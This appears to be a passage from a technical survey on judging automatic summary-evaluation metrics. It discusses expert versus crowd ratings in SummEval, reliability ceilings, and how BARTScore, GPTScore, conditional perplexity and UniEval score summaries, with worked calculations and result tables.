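### Experts and crowdworkers rate different things

Fabbri and colleagues found a Pearson correlation close to 0 between the average crowd and expert scores. The crowd gave the Baltic Sea summary 4.0 for coherence, while the experts gave it 2.0, and the crowd gave the sound summary of the guard's fall only 3.4, while the experts gave it 5.0. Fabbri and colleagues then tested metrics against the expert scores alone.

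Narayanan asked what this split does to the apparent quality of an LLM rater. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. It read the article, the summary and a description of the quality, but did not write an answer. Narayanan took the probability the model gave to each digit from 1 to 5 and calculated the average score those probabilities imply. The same scores were then compared with each group's average, using pooled Pearson correlations:

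| Quality | LLM rater and experts | LLM rater and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would conclude that this rater is worthless from the crowd scores alone, but moderately good from the expert scores alone. The expert scores predict the crowd scores no better than the model does, so the model is not the reason for the low correlation with the crowd. Across six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, but the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.019 and 0.053.

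The last column rules out the simplest explanation, that the crowdworkers clicked at random. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that crowdworkers let their general impression of a summary influence all four scores. If so, the crowd's overall average should at least correlate with the experts', but Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.068. Length does not explain the crowd scores either.

To see what each group was responding to, Narayanan used *eta squared* (η²), the share of the variance in scores that membership of a group explains:

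η² = Σ nₖ(x̄ₖ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is a panel's average score for one summary, x̄ is the average over all summaries, and x̄ₖ is the average over the nₖ summaries in group k. If the groups are the 16 systems, η² is 1 when all of a system's summaries get the same score and that score is not the same for every system. In practice η² is never quite 0, because group averages differ by chance. With 1,600 summaries, chance alone gives an expected η² of 15/1,599, or 0.009, for the 16 systems and 99/1,599, or 0.062, for the 100 articles.

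| Quality | Experts, by system | Experts, by article | Crowd, by system | Crowd, by article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.300 | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.128 |
| Consistency | 0.339 | 0.054 | 0.010 | 0.155 |
| Fluency | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.012 | 0.109 |
| Relevance | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.012 | 0.152 |

The summarization system explains 18 to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores, but no more of the variance in the crowd's scores than expected by chance. The crowd's scores do vary with the article, but that doesn't help someone choose between summarizers. The experts' relevance scores also depend more on the article than on the system, so a pooled correlation is especially likely to overstate the quality of a metric that only distinguishes easy articles from hard ones. The experts' consistency scores show no article effect, as one would hope, because consistency depends on whether each summary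 gets its facts right.

Narayanan does not treat the result as proof that crowdworkers do poor work, since the two groups also followed different procedures and only the experts had a second round. The finding comes from one dataset, one family of models and one prompt. It would be hard to repeat elsewhere, because only SummEval met every requirement for the full analysis among the 13 rating collections Narayanan examined. The two versions of DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot replies, also have separate groups of raters for the same items, but a single model wrote all the replies, so there are no systems to compare.

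### The reliability ceiling

Human ratings contain error, so even a perfect metric would not correlate perfectly with them. The highest correlation it could reach is called the *reliability ceiling*.

Let Y be a panel's average score for a summary, and T the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give it. The panel's error is E, so Y = T + E. If the errors are unrelated to T, the covariance of T and Y is simply the variance of T. A perfect metric outputs T, and its Pearson correlation with the panel is

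r = Var(T) / √[Var(T) × Var(Y)] = √[Var(T) / Var(Y)]

The fraction under the last root is the panel's *reliability*, the share of the variance in its scores that is not error, so the ceiling is the square root of the reliability. Reliability also equals the correlation between two panels of the same kind and size that rate the same summaries separately, because their scores have only T in common.

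*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling from a single round of ratings. It divides the variance of each item's ratings by the number of raters to get the error variance of that item's average, then averages these error variances over all items and subtracts the result from Var(Y) to get Var(T). The method works even when some items have more ratings or more disagreement than others, though Cumlin advises having at least 50 items with three ratings each. To check it, Cumlin split the ratings in four collections, covering speech, films and music, into two halves, whose correlation should equal the squared ceiling. The squared ceiling was 0.798 against an actual correlation of 0.801 for one speech collection, and 0.258 against 0.297 for another with much noisier ratings.

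Narayanan reaches SummEval's ceilings by an older route. For the experts' relevance scores, the calculation is:

1. The correlation between two single experts is 0.453.
2. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to the reliability of an average of three: 3 × 0.453 / (1 + 2 × 0.453) = 0.713.
3. The square root is 0.844, which Narayanan gives as 0.845 from unrounded figures.

The same steps give 0.890 for coherence, 0.943 for fluency and 0.982 for consistency. A metric's correlation is easier to interpret as a share of its ceiling. The LLM rater's correlations for consistency and relevance are close, at 0.605 and 0.594, but the first is 62% of its ceiling and the second is 70%. The LLM rater can also be compared with the correlation between one expert's scores and the average of the other two. That correlation is 0.595 for relevance, so the LLM rater agrees with the experts about as well as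 they agree with each other. It is 0.934 for consistency, far above the LLM rater's 0.605.

SummEval's ceilings are probably too high. Cumlin's method and the Spearman–Brown formula both assume that raters make their errors independently, but the experts who revised their scores could see their colleagues' scores as they did so. If one expert moved towards another's mistake, the calculation counts the shared mistake as part of T.

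A panel that consistently measures the wrong thing can also have a high ceiling. The crowd's ceiling for relevance is 0.907, higher than the experts' 0.845, partly because the crowd has five raters. But the crowd scores are unrelated to the expert scores and do not separate one system from another.

What the crowdworkers agree on is unclear. Their reliability of about 0.83 means that most of the variation in their average scores is repeatable, yet the article explains at most 16% of it and the system explains none. The rest must come from differences between individual summaries. One possible explanation is a data mix-up that matched each set of five crowd scores to the wrong summary of the same article. The crowdworkers would still agree with one another and scores would still vary by article, but any link to the systems would be lost. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published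 agreement figures, but these would be the same with or without such a mix-up.

### When raters are certain and when they are not

A single correlation averages over summaries that all the experts saw alike and summaries that split them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, separated the two. They sorted SummEval's summaries by how many of the three experts gave the median score, then compared three LLM raters with the experts in each group. These are the results for one of them, Mistral Large 2:

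| Summaries | Share of all | Experts with one another (α) | LLM rater with expert median (α) | LLM rater with expert median (Spearman's ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, all | 100% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Coherence, experts unanimous | 12% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Coherence, experts all differ | 21% | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Relevance, all | 100% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Relevance, experts unanimous | 14% | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
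| Relevance, experts all differ | 19% | −0.09 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Across all summaries, the LLM rater agrees with the experts almost as well as they agree with one another. Its agreement with the experts is far lower than their agreement with one another on summaries where they were unanimous, but appears to be higher on summaries where they all gave different scores.

That last result is an artefact of selecting summaries on which people disagree, which guarantees low agreement between people. Elangovan and colleagues showed this in a simulation where a random labeller seemed to match human labels better than humans matched each other, as long as enough of the items were contested. When two people have given different labels, a random third label matches either one of them or neither, so its agreement with them can't be lower than their agreement with each other. On items with unanimous labels,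 the random labeller clearly did worse than people.

Rank correlation varies less with expert agreement. The LLM rater's ρ for relevance rises from 0.42 on the summaries the experts disagreed on most to 0.71 on the unanimous ones, but for coherence it hardly changes. The rise for relevance may not be due to certainty alone. The experts agreed more often on scores of 1 and 5 than on those in between, so the unanimous group probably contains more very good and very bad summaries, which are easier to rank.

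The correlation also hides that Mistral never gave a 1 for coherence and almost never a 5, whereas the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. A developer who used Mistral's scores to pick out excellent summaries would find almost none. Elangovan and colleagues recommend plotting the scores and reporting results separately for each level of human agreement. They also propose a measure that compares the distributions of human and machine scores, instead of assuming that each summary has one correct score.

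### Newsroom and the effect of easy comparisons

Metric developers also often use the news-summary ratings from *Newsroom* (2018), a dataset of 1.3 million articles and summaries. Seven systems summarised 60 articles, 20 from each of three groups that differ in how closely the reference summary copies the article. Three Mechanical Turk workers scored each of the 420 summaries for informativeness, relevance, fluency and coherence. They judged relevance by whether the summary's details were consistent with the article's, so this rating is closer to SummEval's consistency than to its relevance.

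The Newsroom crowdworkers, unlike SummEval's, distinguished between systems. Their average rating over the four questions ran from 2.40, for a neural system that wrote every word itself, to 4.08, for copying the article's first three sentences. The same two systems scored 2.66 and 4.13 for fluency, whereas 15 of the 17 systems in SummEval have fluency averages between 4.42 and 4.94. The datasets differ less on coherence, where SummEval's averages cover a wider range than Newsroom's, from 2.28 to 4.18, though more of its systems fall between the extremes.

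A metric's correlation rises when the systems differ more in quality, even if the metric itself is no better. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality of a text plus error with a variance of 1. Its correlation with true quality is √[V / (V + 1)], where V is the variance of quality among the texts. If V is 4, the correlation is 0.89. If the texts are more alike and V is 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.58, although the metric's error is the same. A high correlation on Newsroom may therefore mean only that a metric can tell fluent copied sentences from badly garbled ones, which is much easier than choosing between two modern summarizers.

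One of the seven systems, Fragments, also distorts comparisons with ROUGE. It joins every stretch of wording that the article shares with the reference summary, to get the highest possible ROUGE score. On the full test set its ROUGE-1 score is 88, against 30 for copying the article's first three sentences. The raters gave it 3.06 for coherence and the copied sentences 4.08. Scores from a metric that doesn't use the reference summary can't be inflated this way, so part of any lead that reference-free metrics have over ROUGE on Newsroom may come from this one system.

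## BARTScore and GPTScore: scoring text by its probability

BARTScore and GPTScore score a summary by its likelihood instead of checking for particular faults. Both rely on the assumption that a model trained on large amounts of ordinary writing will assign a lower probability to a summary that contains invented facts, broken grammar or sudden changes of subject.

### The formula

Language models assign their probabilities to word-pieces, also called tokens, rather than to whole words. A common word is usually one piece, and a rare name may be several. When a model generates text, it picks one of the likely next pieces. When it scores an existing summary, it generates nothing. The program feeds it the article and then the summary, and records the probability of each piece that the summary actually contains. The score is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities:

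score = (1/m) × Σ log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, x)

Here h is the summary, m is the number of tokens in it, and x is the text the model receives before the summary. In BARTScore, x is the article, and in GPTScore it also includes an instruction. The probability of each token depends on x and on the tokens before it in the summary.

Suppose a model gives the three pieces of a summary probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural logarithms of these are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, and the summary's score is their average, −0.77. Raising e to the power of −0.77 gives 0.46, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. A score of 0 would mean that every piece had a probability of 1, and scores have no lower limit.

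The averaging matters because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a plain sum tends to fall as a text gets longer. The three pieces above add up to −2.30. Six pieces, with each of those probabilities appearing twice, would add up to −4.61, even though they are just as predictable on average. Yuan and colleagues also tried ignoring common words and giving rare words more weight, but neither worked better than treating all pieces equally.

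*Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) gives word-by-word scores for a faulty translation. The reference text is "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday", and the translation is "Jerry went to the bookstore happily with friend Friday". Given the reference text, "Jerry" has a log probability of −15.90, whereas "Mike" would have −4.44. The added word "happily" has −13.21. Correcting the name and deleting "happily" raises the sentence's score from −3.81 to −1.89. The word "friend" has −4.78 after "with" but −0.10 after "with my", so a missing word lowers the probability of the word after it.

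The example also shows two weaknesses. The word "went", a harmless change from "goes", scores −2.67, lower than many correct words, so the score mixes serious errors with matters of style. Averaging also reduces the effect of a single error. Replacing "Jerry" with "Mike" raises this short sentence's score by 0.96, but in a summary of 60 pieces the same correction would raise it by only about 0.19. One false name in a long and otherwise smooth summary therefore has little effect on the score, even if a person checking consistency would mark the summary down heavily.

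### BARTScore's four directions

BART is a neural network that learned to write by restoring damaged text. One half takes in a text and the other half predicts a text from it. Yuan and colleagues could therefore choose which text goes in and which one gets the score:

| Direction | The model receives | The model scores | Needs a reference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to text | the article | the summary | no |
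| Reference to text | the reference summary | the summary | yes |
| Text to reference | the summary | the reference summary | yes |
| Both | the average of the two reference directions | | yes |

*BARTScore: Evaluating Generated Text as Text Generation* chooses which text to score, and which to condition on, according to what the human raters judged. On REALSumm, where raters counted how many facts from the reference summary appear in the system's summary, it scores the reference summary given the system's. For every quality rated in SummEval and Newsroom, it scores the system's summary given the source, the only direction that needs no reference.

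On SummEval, each summary's single BARTScore is compared with separate human ratings of coherence, consistency and fluency. BARTScore therefore cannot rate a summary high for fluency and low for consistency. If it correlates more strongly with coherence than with fluency, the difference comes entirely from the human ratings.

The model behind the score varies, and Yuan and colleagues tested four versions. The plain version uses BART as released. The news-tuned version was trained further on the articles and reference summaries of CNN/DailyMail. The third is the news-tuned version trained further on 30,000 pairs of paraphrases, which took less than an hour on two graphics cards. The fourth adds stock phrases such as "in short" to whichever of the others did best on the dataset.

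### Results on SummEval and Newsroom

These are the Spearman correlations, which are averages of within-input correlations:

| Version | SummEval coherence | SummEval consistency | SummEval fluency | Newsroom coherence | Newsroom fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.322 | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.679 | 0.670 |
| News-tuned | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.653 | 0.640 |
| News and paraphrases | 0.424 | 0.401 | 0.378 | 0.657 | 0.652 |
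| Best version plus phrases | 0.407 | 0.378 | 0.338 | 0.701 | 0.679 |
| PRISM | 0.249 | 0.345 | 0.254 | 0.573 | 0.532 |

PRISM, an older probability metric, scores paraphrases with a translation model trained from scratch. It slightly outperformed plain BARTScore on SummEval's consistency and fluency ratings. BARTScore's lead on SummEval therefore depends on its extra training, not just on scoring by probability.

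Training BART on news summaries raised its SummEval correlation for coherence from 0.322 to 0.448. SummEval's articles come from the CNN/DailyMail test set, so the tuned model had been trained on the same kind of articles and summaries, though not the same ones. On Newsroom, the same training slightly lowered the correlations. Yuan and colleagues suggest that there was little left to gain, because Newsroom's seven systems differ so clearly in quality that plain BART already separates them. Because those comparisons are easy, the high Newsroom figures are also a poor guide to how well BARTScore would compare two modern summarizers. The closer match between the training data and SummEval may also explain why news training helped there and not on Newsroom. A developer scoring summaries of medical notes, for example, should probably expect correlations closer to plain BART's on SummEval unless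 suitable training data exist.

Yuan and colleagues report that BARTScore had the best result in 16 of 22 test settings, which cover translation and text written from structured data as well as summarization. But the best version of BARTScore varies, and on SummEval it is the news-tuned version for coherence and the version with paraphrase training for consistency and fluency. Someone scoring new summaries has to choose a version before any human ratings exist, and will sometimes choose the wrong one. A wrong choice among the three tuned versions makes a moderate difference, up to 0.04 on these ratings, and choosing the plain version makes a larger one.

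### Tests of factual accuracy

Yuan and colleagues also tested BARTScore on two datasets that cover only factual accuracy. *Rank19* has 373 sentences from source texts, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. A metric succeeds if it scores the correct sentence higher, so random guessing would succeed half the time.

*QAGS* refers to both a question-answering metric for checking facts and the ratings its makers collected. The ratings cover 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 239 from XSUM, a dataset of very short summaries. Annotators judged whether each sentence was factually correct. A single system wrote all the summaries in each set, so a metric's correlation with the ratings shows whether it can find that system's false summaries, not whether it can rank systems.

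| Metric | Rank19 (share correct) | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail (Pearson) | QAGS, XSUM (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, plain | 0.684 | 0.661 | 0.009 |
| BARTScore, news-tuned | 0.836 | 0.735 | 0.184 |
| BARTScore, news and paraphrases | 0.788 | 0.680 | 0.074 |
| BARTScore, news-tuned plus phrases | 0.796 | 0.719 | 0.094 |
| QAGS metric | 0.721 | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| BERTScore | 0.713 | 0.576 | 0.024 |
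| People | 0.839 | none | none |

On Rank19, the news-tuned version chose correctly 83.6% of the time and people 83.9%, a difference of about one of the 373 cases. FactCC, a classifier built for checking facts, scored 70.0%. The task suits a probability metric because both sentences summarise the same source, so anything that makes the source hard to predict from affects both scores. The sentences are also short, so a wrong word affects the score more than it would in a full summary.

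On the two QAGS sets, the correlation is strong for the CNN/DailyMail summaries, at 0.735, but only 0.184 for the XSUM summaries. The XSUM figure is the best in the table, but it explains only about 3% of the variance in the ratings. A BART model wrote the XSUM summaries, so another BART model may assign high probability even to their false statements. Fu and colleagues also found low correlations on the XSUM set with other models. The 19 models used for GPTScore averaged 0.190 without an instruction and 0.202 with one, and the best of them reached 0.288.

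Paraphrase training lowered the results on all three factuality tests. Yuan and colleagues expected this, because a summary is not a paraphrase of its article. But the same training raised the correlation with consistency on SummEval from 0.382 to 0.401, even though the factuality tests and SummEval's consistency ratings nominally measure the same quality.

### Stock phrases and copied summaries

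The stock phrases are meant to make scoring more like the writing tasks the model was trained on. A summary naturally follows "to sum up", for example. Yuan and colleagues started with "in summary" and collected synonyms from a website until they had 70 phrases, including "in a nutshell", "to cut a long story short" and "bringing up the rear". They scored the summary with each phrase in front of it and averaged the 70 scores.

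The phrases had mixed effects on the correlations with human ratings of coherence, consistency and fluency. On SummEval, they lowered the correlations for coherence (0.448 to 0.407), fluency (0.356 to 0.338) and consistency (0.382 to 0.378). On Newsroom, they raised coherence from 0.679 to 0.701 and fluency from 0.670 to 0.679. All three factuality results fell. Yuan and colleagues found that almost all the individual phrases improved the correlation with ratings of content, few improved it for factuality, and there was no clear pattern for coherence and fluency.

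The results may differ between datasets because the phrases were added to different models. The best version on Newsroom was plain BART, which was not trained to summarise and may have needed the cue. The best version on SummEval was fine-tuned to summarise news, so it already produces summaries without a cue, and probably few of the reference summaries in its training data began with "in a nutshell".

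Even for content, the gains are smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text reports gains of up to 0.072 on Newsroom and 0.055 on SummEval, but these match the paper's results only when the baseline is the paraphrase-trained version. Over the version that seems to have received the phrases, the gains are 0.040 and 0.012.

BARTScore is also weaker on *extractive* systems, which copy whole sentences from the article. Yuan and colleagues ranked the 24 systems in REALSumm by human ratings and by BARTScore, and found that BARTScore ranked the ten extractive systems less accurately than the 14 *abstractive* ones, which write their own sentences. They argue that the problem will shrink as extractive systems go out of use, which is reasonable, though a modern system can still copy long passages. The test probably used the text-to-reference direction, as their other REALSumm results do, so it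 is indirect evidence about the reference-free score.

### GPTScore: naming the quality in an instruction

BARTScore gives each summary one score for all qualities because its input doesn't depend on the quality being judged. GPTScore adds an instruction for each quality to the input x. For fluency, the instruction is "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text". The article follows, then "Tl;dr" (short for "too long; didn't read"), and then the summary, which is the only part scored. For coherence, the instruction specifies "a coherent summary", and for consistency it specifies one that is "factually consistent". The phrase "factually consistent" is closer to what SummEval's experts judged than the general question Fu and colleagues use to define consistency.

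The instruction changes the probabilities of the summary's words, but it does not make the model check the summary for the named quality. If the fluency instruction raised the score of every summary of an article by 0.1, their ranking would stay the same, and so would the correlation with human judgements. The instruction helps only if it raises the scores of fluent summaries more than those of clumsy ones.

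Fu and colleagues tested 19 models, from FLAN-T5-small with 80 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion:

- five versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI ran on its own servers;
- GPT-2 in three sizes, and GPT-J, which they group with it;
- five sizes of OPT;
- five sizes of FLAN-T5, whose makers trained it to follow instructions.

GPTScore can also include worked examples, called demonstrations, before the text. Fu and colleagues report results with demonstrations for translation and for text written from structured data, but not for summaries. In translation, the average correlation with fluency ratings was 0.102 without an instruction, 0.111 with one, and 0.160 with an instruction and demonstrations. Results for accuracy improved little beyond four demonstrations, and one or two could make the smallest GPT-3 model perform worse. Demonstrations might help with summaries too, but each one would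 have to include a whole article.

For dialogue, GPTScore gives the model the conversation and a question, such as whether the replies are fluently written. The score is based on the probability of the answer "Yes", rather than the probability of the reply itself.

### How much the instructions help

OpenAI charged by the token, so Fu and colleagues scored random subsets of the benchmarks. Here are the average within-input Spearman correlations on their SummEval subset, including BARTScore's on the same texts. Their paper multiplies correlations by 100, so 0.402 appears there as 40.2.

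| Scorer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 models, no instruction (average) | 0.380 | 0.404 | 0.358 |
| 19 models, with instruction (average) | 0.402 | 0.414 | 0.372 |
| BARTScore, plain | 0.297 | 0.308 | 0.246 |
| BARTScore, news-tuned | 0.425 | 0.358 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3 babbage, with instruction | 0.452 | 0.414 | 0.391 |
| FLAN-T5-Large, with instruction | 0.451 | 0.425 | 0.416 |

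Instructions raise Spearman's ρ by an average of 0.022 for coherence, 0.010 for consistency and 0.014 for fluency. These gains are small. For an article with 16 summaries, a rise of 0.022 means that the sum of squared rank differences falls by 15, from about 422 to 407. Moving one summary from four places too high to its correct rank would have about the same effect.

The averages also hide differences between models. For coherence, the instruction raised the correlation of the smallest OPT model from 0.334 to 0.376, but lowered that of GPT-3 curie from 0.413 to 0.408. For fluency, it helped FLAN-T5-Large (0.393 to 0.416) and hurt FLAN-T5-small (0.356 to 0.347). On Newsroom there was almost no effect: the average for coherence was 0.715 both with and without an instruction, and the averages for the other three qualities changed by 0.005 or less. (The Newsroom results include a column labelled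 consistency, which Newsroom's raters did not score, so some of the labels must be wrong.)

Changing the model has a much larger effect than adding an instruction. Without any instruction, the 19 models average 0.083 higher than plain BARTScore for coherence and 0.112 higher for fluency. Model size is not the most important factor, though. FLAN-T5-small reached 0.370 for consistency without an instruction, above the 0.358 of news-tuned BARTScore, and Fu and colleagues found the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 davinci-001 barely better on summaries than the 6.7-billion-parameter curie. News-tuned BARTScore scores higher than the average GPTScore with instructions for coherence and fluency, but lower for consistency.

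The subset shows how much a correlation can depend on the choice of texts. These are the figures for the same two versions of BARTScore on the full SummEval data and on the subset:

| Version | Coherence, full | Coherence, subset | Consistency, full | Consistency, subset | Fluency, full | Fluency, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News-tuned | 0.448 | 0.425 | 0.382 | 0.358 | 0.356 | 0.381 |
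| News and paraphrases | 0.424 | 0.425 | 0.401 | 0.370 | 0.378 | 0.405 |

The metric is unchanged, but its correlations change by up to 0.031, more than the average gain from instructions for any of the three qualities. The news-tuned version's lead for coherence also disappears. This doesn't undermine the gains from instructions, because Fu and colleagues compared scores with and without an instruction on the same texts, and many of the differences for individual models passed a significance test. But a difference of two or three hundredths between a GPTScore correlation from one paper and a BARTScore correlation from another is too small to show which metric is better.

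The summary results don't show whether the instructions separate the qualities, because they compare each instruction only with ratings of the quality it names. If the fluency instruction improved the match with coherence ratings as much as the coherence instruction did, both would be acting only as general prompts for a good summary. The dialogue tests give some evidence of this, since adding other qualities to a question about whether replies were interesting brought the score closer to people's ratings of interest.

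### Which GPTScore models still exist

On 4 January 2024, OpenAI shut down all five GPT-3 models that Fu and colleagues used, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. The replacement it recommended, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was due to shut down on 28 September 2026, as were babbage-002 and davinci-002, the successors to the original base models.

The GPT-3 rows in the GPTScore results therefore can't be reproduced exactly. Switching to a newer OpenAI model would mean validating the metric again, and the model would have to return probabilities for text it is given, not just text it writes. The other 14 models can be downloaded, so anyone can rerun those parts of the study. Using an open model loses little accuracy, since FLAN-T5-Large did about as well on SummEval as the GPT-3 babbage model.

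The name GPTScore is now also used for a different method. *ChartDiff* (Ye, 2026), a benchmark for summaries that compare two charts, cites Fu and colleagues for its "GPT Score", but it uses GPT-5.4 as an LLM rater, which marks each summary in response to a grading prompt and ignores the summary's probability. Ye reports a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.91 with human ratings of 300 summaries, which is not evidence for the probability method. The correlation is also hard to compare with SummEval results, because the average marks of the models in the benchmark ranged from 1.45 to 4.95, and such large differences in quality make a high correlation easier to reach.

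### Conditional perplexity

The same calculation has returned under another name. In December 2025, Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, defined the *conditional perplexity* of a summary S given an article I:

conditional perplexity = exp(−(1/|S|) × Σ log P(sᵢ | I, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁))

Conditional perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average log probability. For the three pieces with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, it is about 2.15, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between roughly two equally likely pieces. Lower values are better. With the same model, conditional perplexity and the average log probability rank summaries in opposite orders, so their Spearman and Kendall correlations with human ratings differ only in sign. Pearson's r can also differ in size, because the exponential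 function stretches the differences between poor summaries.

Sadeghi and colleagues calculated conditional perplexity with phi-2, an open model from Microsoft, and compared it on SummEval with simpler features, including word counts, readability formulas and the similarity between embeddings of the article and the summary. Conditional perplexity had the strongest correlation with human ratings of relevance and coherence, and with ratings from several GPT models.

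The study supports the basic idea with a newer model that was not trained specifically on news summaries. But the comparison was not very demanding, because most of the competing features don't use the article, and it did not include BARTScore. Sadeghi and colleagues did not test consistency or fluency, and their charts show the correlations for individual features without exact values.

They also conclude that GPT models rely on such statistical features when they rate text. The correlation alone does not establish this, because a badly written summary would get a poor rating and a high perplexity even if the GPT model did not calculate any such features. They tested the idea by listing useful measures, such as perplexity and readability formulas, in the rating prompt. For coherence, the Pearson correlation with human ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.32 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.35 to 0.40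 for GPT-4.1-nano, but only from 0.21 to 0.22 for GPT-4o-mini. For relevance, the gains were 0.02 or less. The correlations may have risen only because a more detailed prompt made the models rate more carefully.

### Cost, repeatability and the meaning of a score

Probability metrics need no rated examples, so they can score a new kind of text immediately. They are also cheap to run. BART runs on an ordinary graphics card, and OpenAI's babbage model, when it was available, cost $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for the largest models.

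The results are repeatable as long as the model remains available, because the calculation doesn't choose words at random. Lu and colleagues reran the official BARTScore code on SummEval and got 0.447 for coherence, 0.381 for consistency and 0.356 for fluency, against the original 0.448, 0.382 and 0.356. Their figures for Newsroom, Rank19 and QAGS were just as close to the originals.

BARTScore++ was designed to treat serious errors differently from small ones. It corrects a text by repeatedly finding the least probable word and replacing it, deleting it or inserting another word beside it, whichever raises the score most. The increase in score measures obvious errors, and the remaining gap to an ideal score measures subtler ones. BARTScore++ adds the two with separate weights. On SummEval, its correlation with human judgements was hardly different from BARTScore's. It stayed at 0.447 for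 coherence and rose from 0.381 to 0.385 for consistency and from 0.356 to 0.357 for fluency. With equal weights, the corrected text's score cancels out of the sum and the ranking of an article's summaries doesn't change, so any gain has to come from unequal weights.

A single score is hard to interpret. Whether −2 is a good score depends on the model and the article, so a fixed cut-off is risky. Even among summaries of one article, a difference of 0.2 could come from a single false name or from slightly unusual wording throughout. The log probabilities of individual words, as in the Jerry example, are more informative, but someone still has to decide which improbable words are errors.

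A single score can correlate well with human ratings of three qualities at once. If the ratings all correlate with one another at c, the highest correlation that one score can have with all three equally is √[(1 + 2c)/3]. For three unrelated qualities, c is 0 and the limit is 0.58. If c is 0.5, the limit is 0.82. The news-tuned BARTScore's correlations of 0.448, 0.382 and 0.356 are well below even the lower limit, so its use of a single number does not explain why they are low.

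For the same reason, these correlations are weak evidence that BARTScore measures coherence, consistency or fluency in particular. A score that tracked only a summary's overall quality could produce the same correlations. It would help in choosing the better of two summaries, but not in identifying their faults.

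## UniEval: scoring text by answering yes-or-no questions

BARTScore gives each summary a single number, and GPTScore's instructions change that number only a little. UniEval scores each quality separately, because Zhong and colleagues trained one model to recognise a different kind of damaged text for each quality. The model is T5-large, an open Google language model with about 770 million parameters. They trained it without human ratings because collecting enough would have cost too much.

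### From a question to a score

UniEval turns each quality into a question and pairs it with some text:

| Quality | Question | Text supplied with it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" | the summary and the article |
| Consistency | "Is this claim consistent with the document?" | one sentence of the summary, and the article |
| Fluency | "Is this a fluent paragraph?" | one sentence of the summary |
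| Relevance | "Is this summary relevant to the reference?" | the summary and the reference summary |

The score compares the probabilities that the model assigns to two possible answers:

score = P("Yes") / [P("Yes") + P("No")]

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. The remaining 0.60 is spread over other words and does not affect the score. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 would also give 0.75.

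For consistency and fluency, UniEval scores each sentence and takes the average. If the three sentences of a summary score 0.96, 0.90 and 0.12 for consistency, the summary gets 0.66. One false name can lower a short summary's score by up to a third, whereas BARTScore averages over every word-piece, so a single false name barely changes the score. This advantage shrinks as summaries get longer. In a ten-sentence summary, a sentence scoring 0.12 would lower the average by only about 0.08.

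### Making bad summaries out of good ones

UniEval is one of a family of metrics trained on what Ito and colleagues call pseudo-judgements. The developer labels a human-written text "good" and a damaged copy "bad", then trains a model to tell them apart. Producing training data this way takes very little effort, but the labels may not match people's judgements of the same texts.

For each quality, Zhong and colleagues prepared 30,000 examples from the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, half good and half bad. The good ones were texts such as the dataset's reference summaries. They made the bad ones as follows:

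- For coherence, they searched for similar summaries with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. They then replaced one sentence with a sentence from one of the summaries they found. The search makes the task harder, since the intruding sentence is often about a related subject.
- For consistency, they swapped words for their opposites, changed numbers, exchanged names or cut out parts of a sentence. One damaged sentence states that a request "wasn't rejected by Mr Justice Tugendhat" and that the Court of Appeal upheld "that decision".
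- For fluency, they picked a random run of words, five on average, and repeated, deleted or shuffled it. One result begins "Jack Bowlby's body discovered at Cheltenham College at Cheltenham College."
- For relevance, they used the coherence method but replaced several sentences instead of one.

The summaries used as positive examples are not always coherent. Expert raters gave CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries an average of only 3.26 out of 5 for coherence. One of the paper's own examples of a coherent summary has a sentence about a murder suspect's contradictory statements, followed by one about the make of the shotgun. A model trained on such pairs learns to treat a loose list of facts from one article as coherent, as long as no sentence comes from elsewhere.

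### Practice tasks and the order of training

Before the model saw any damaged summaries, Zhong and colleagues trained it on 185,523 yes-or-no questions from existing datasets. These *intermediate tasks* have nothing to do with grading, but they exercise related skills. To find out what each task contributed, the researchers left them out one at a time and retrained versions of UniEval that each covered a single quality. The last column shows the largest resulting drop in Spearman's ρ on SummEval:

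| Intermediate task | Examples | What the model decides | Largest drop without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 85,801 | whether a text supports a claim, or two sentences mean the same | consistency, 0.472 to 0.417 |
| Opening sentence | 60,000 | whether a sentence is the first one of a given news article | coherence, 0.546 to 0.498 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 9,594 | whether a sentence is grammatical | fluency, 0.433 to 0.415 |
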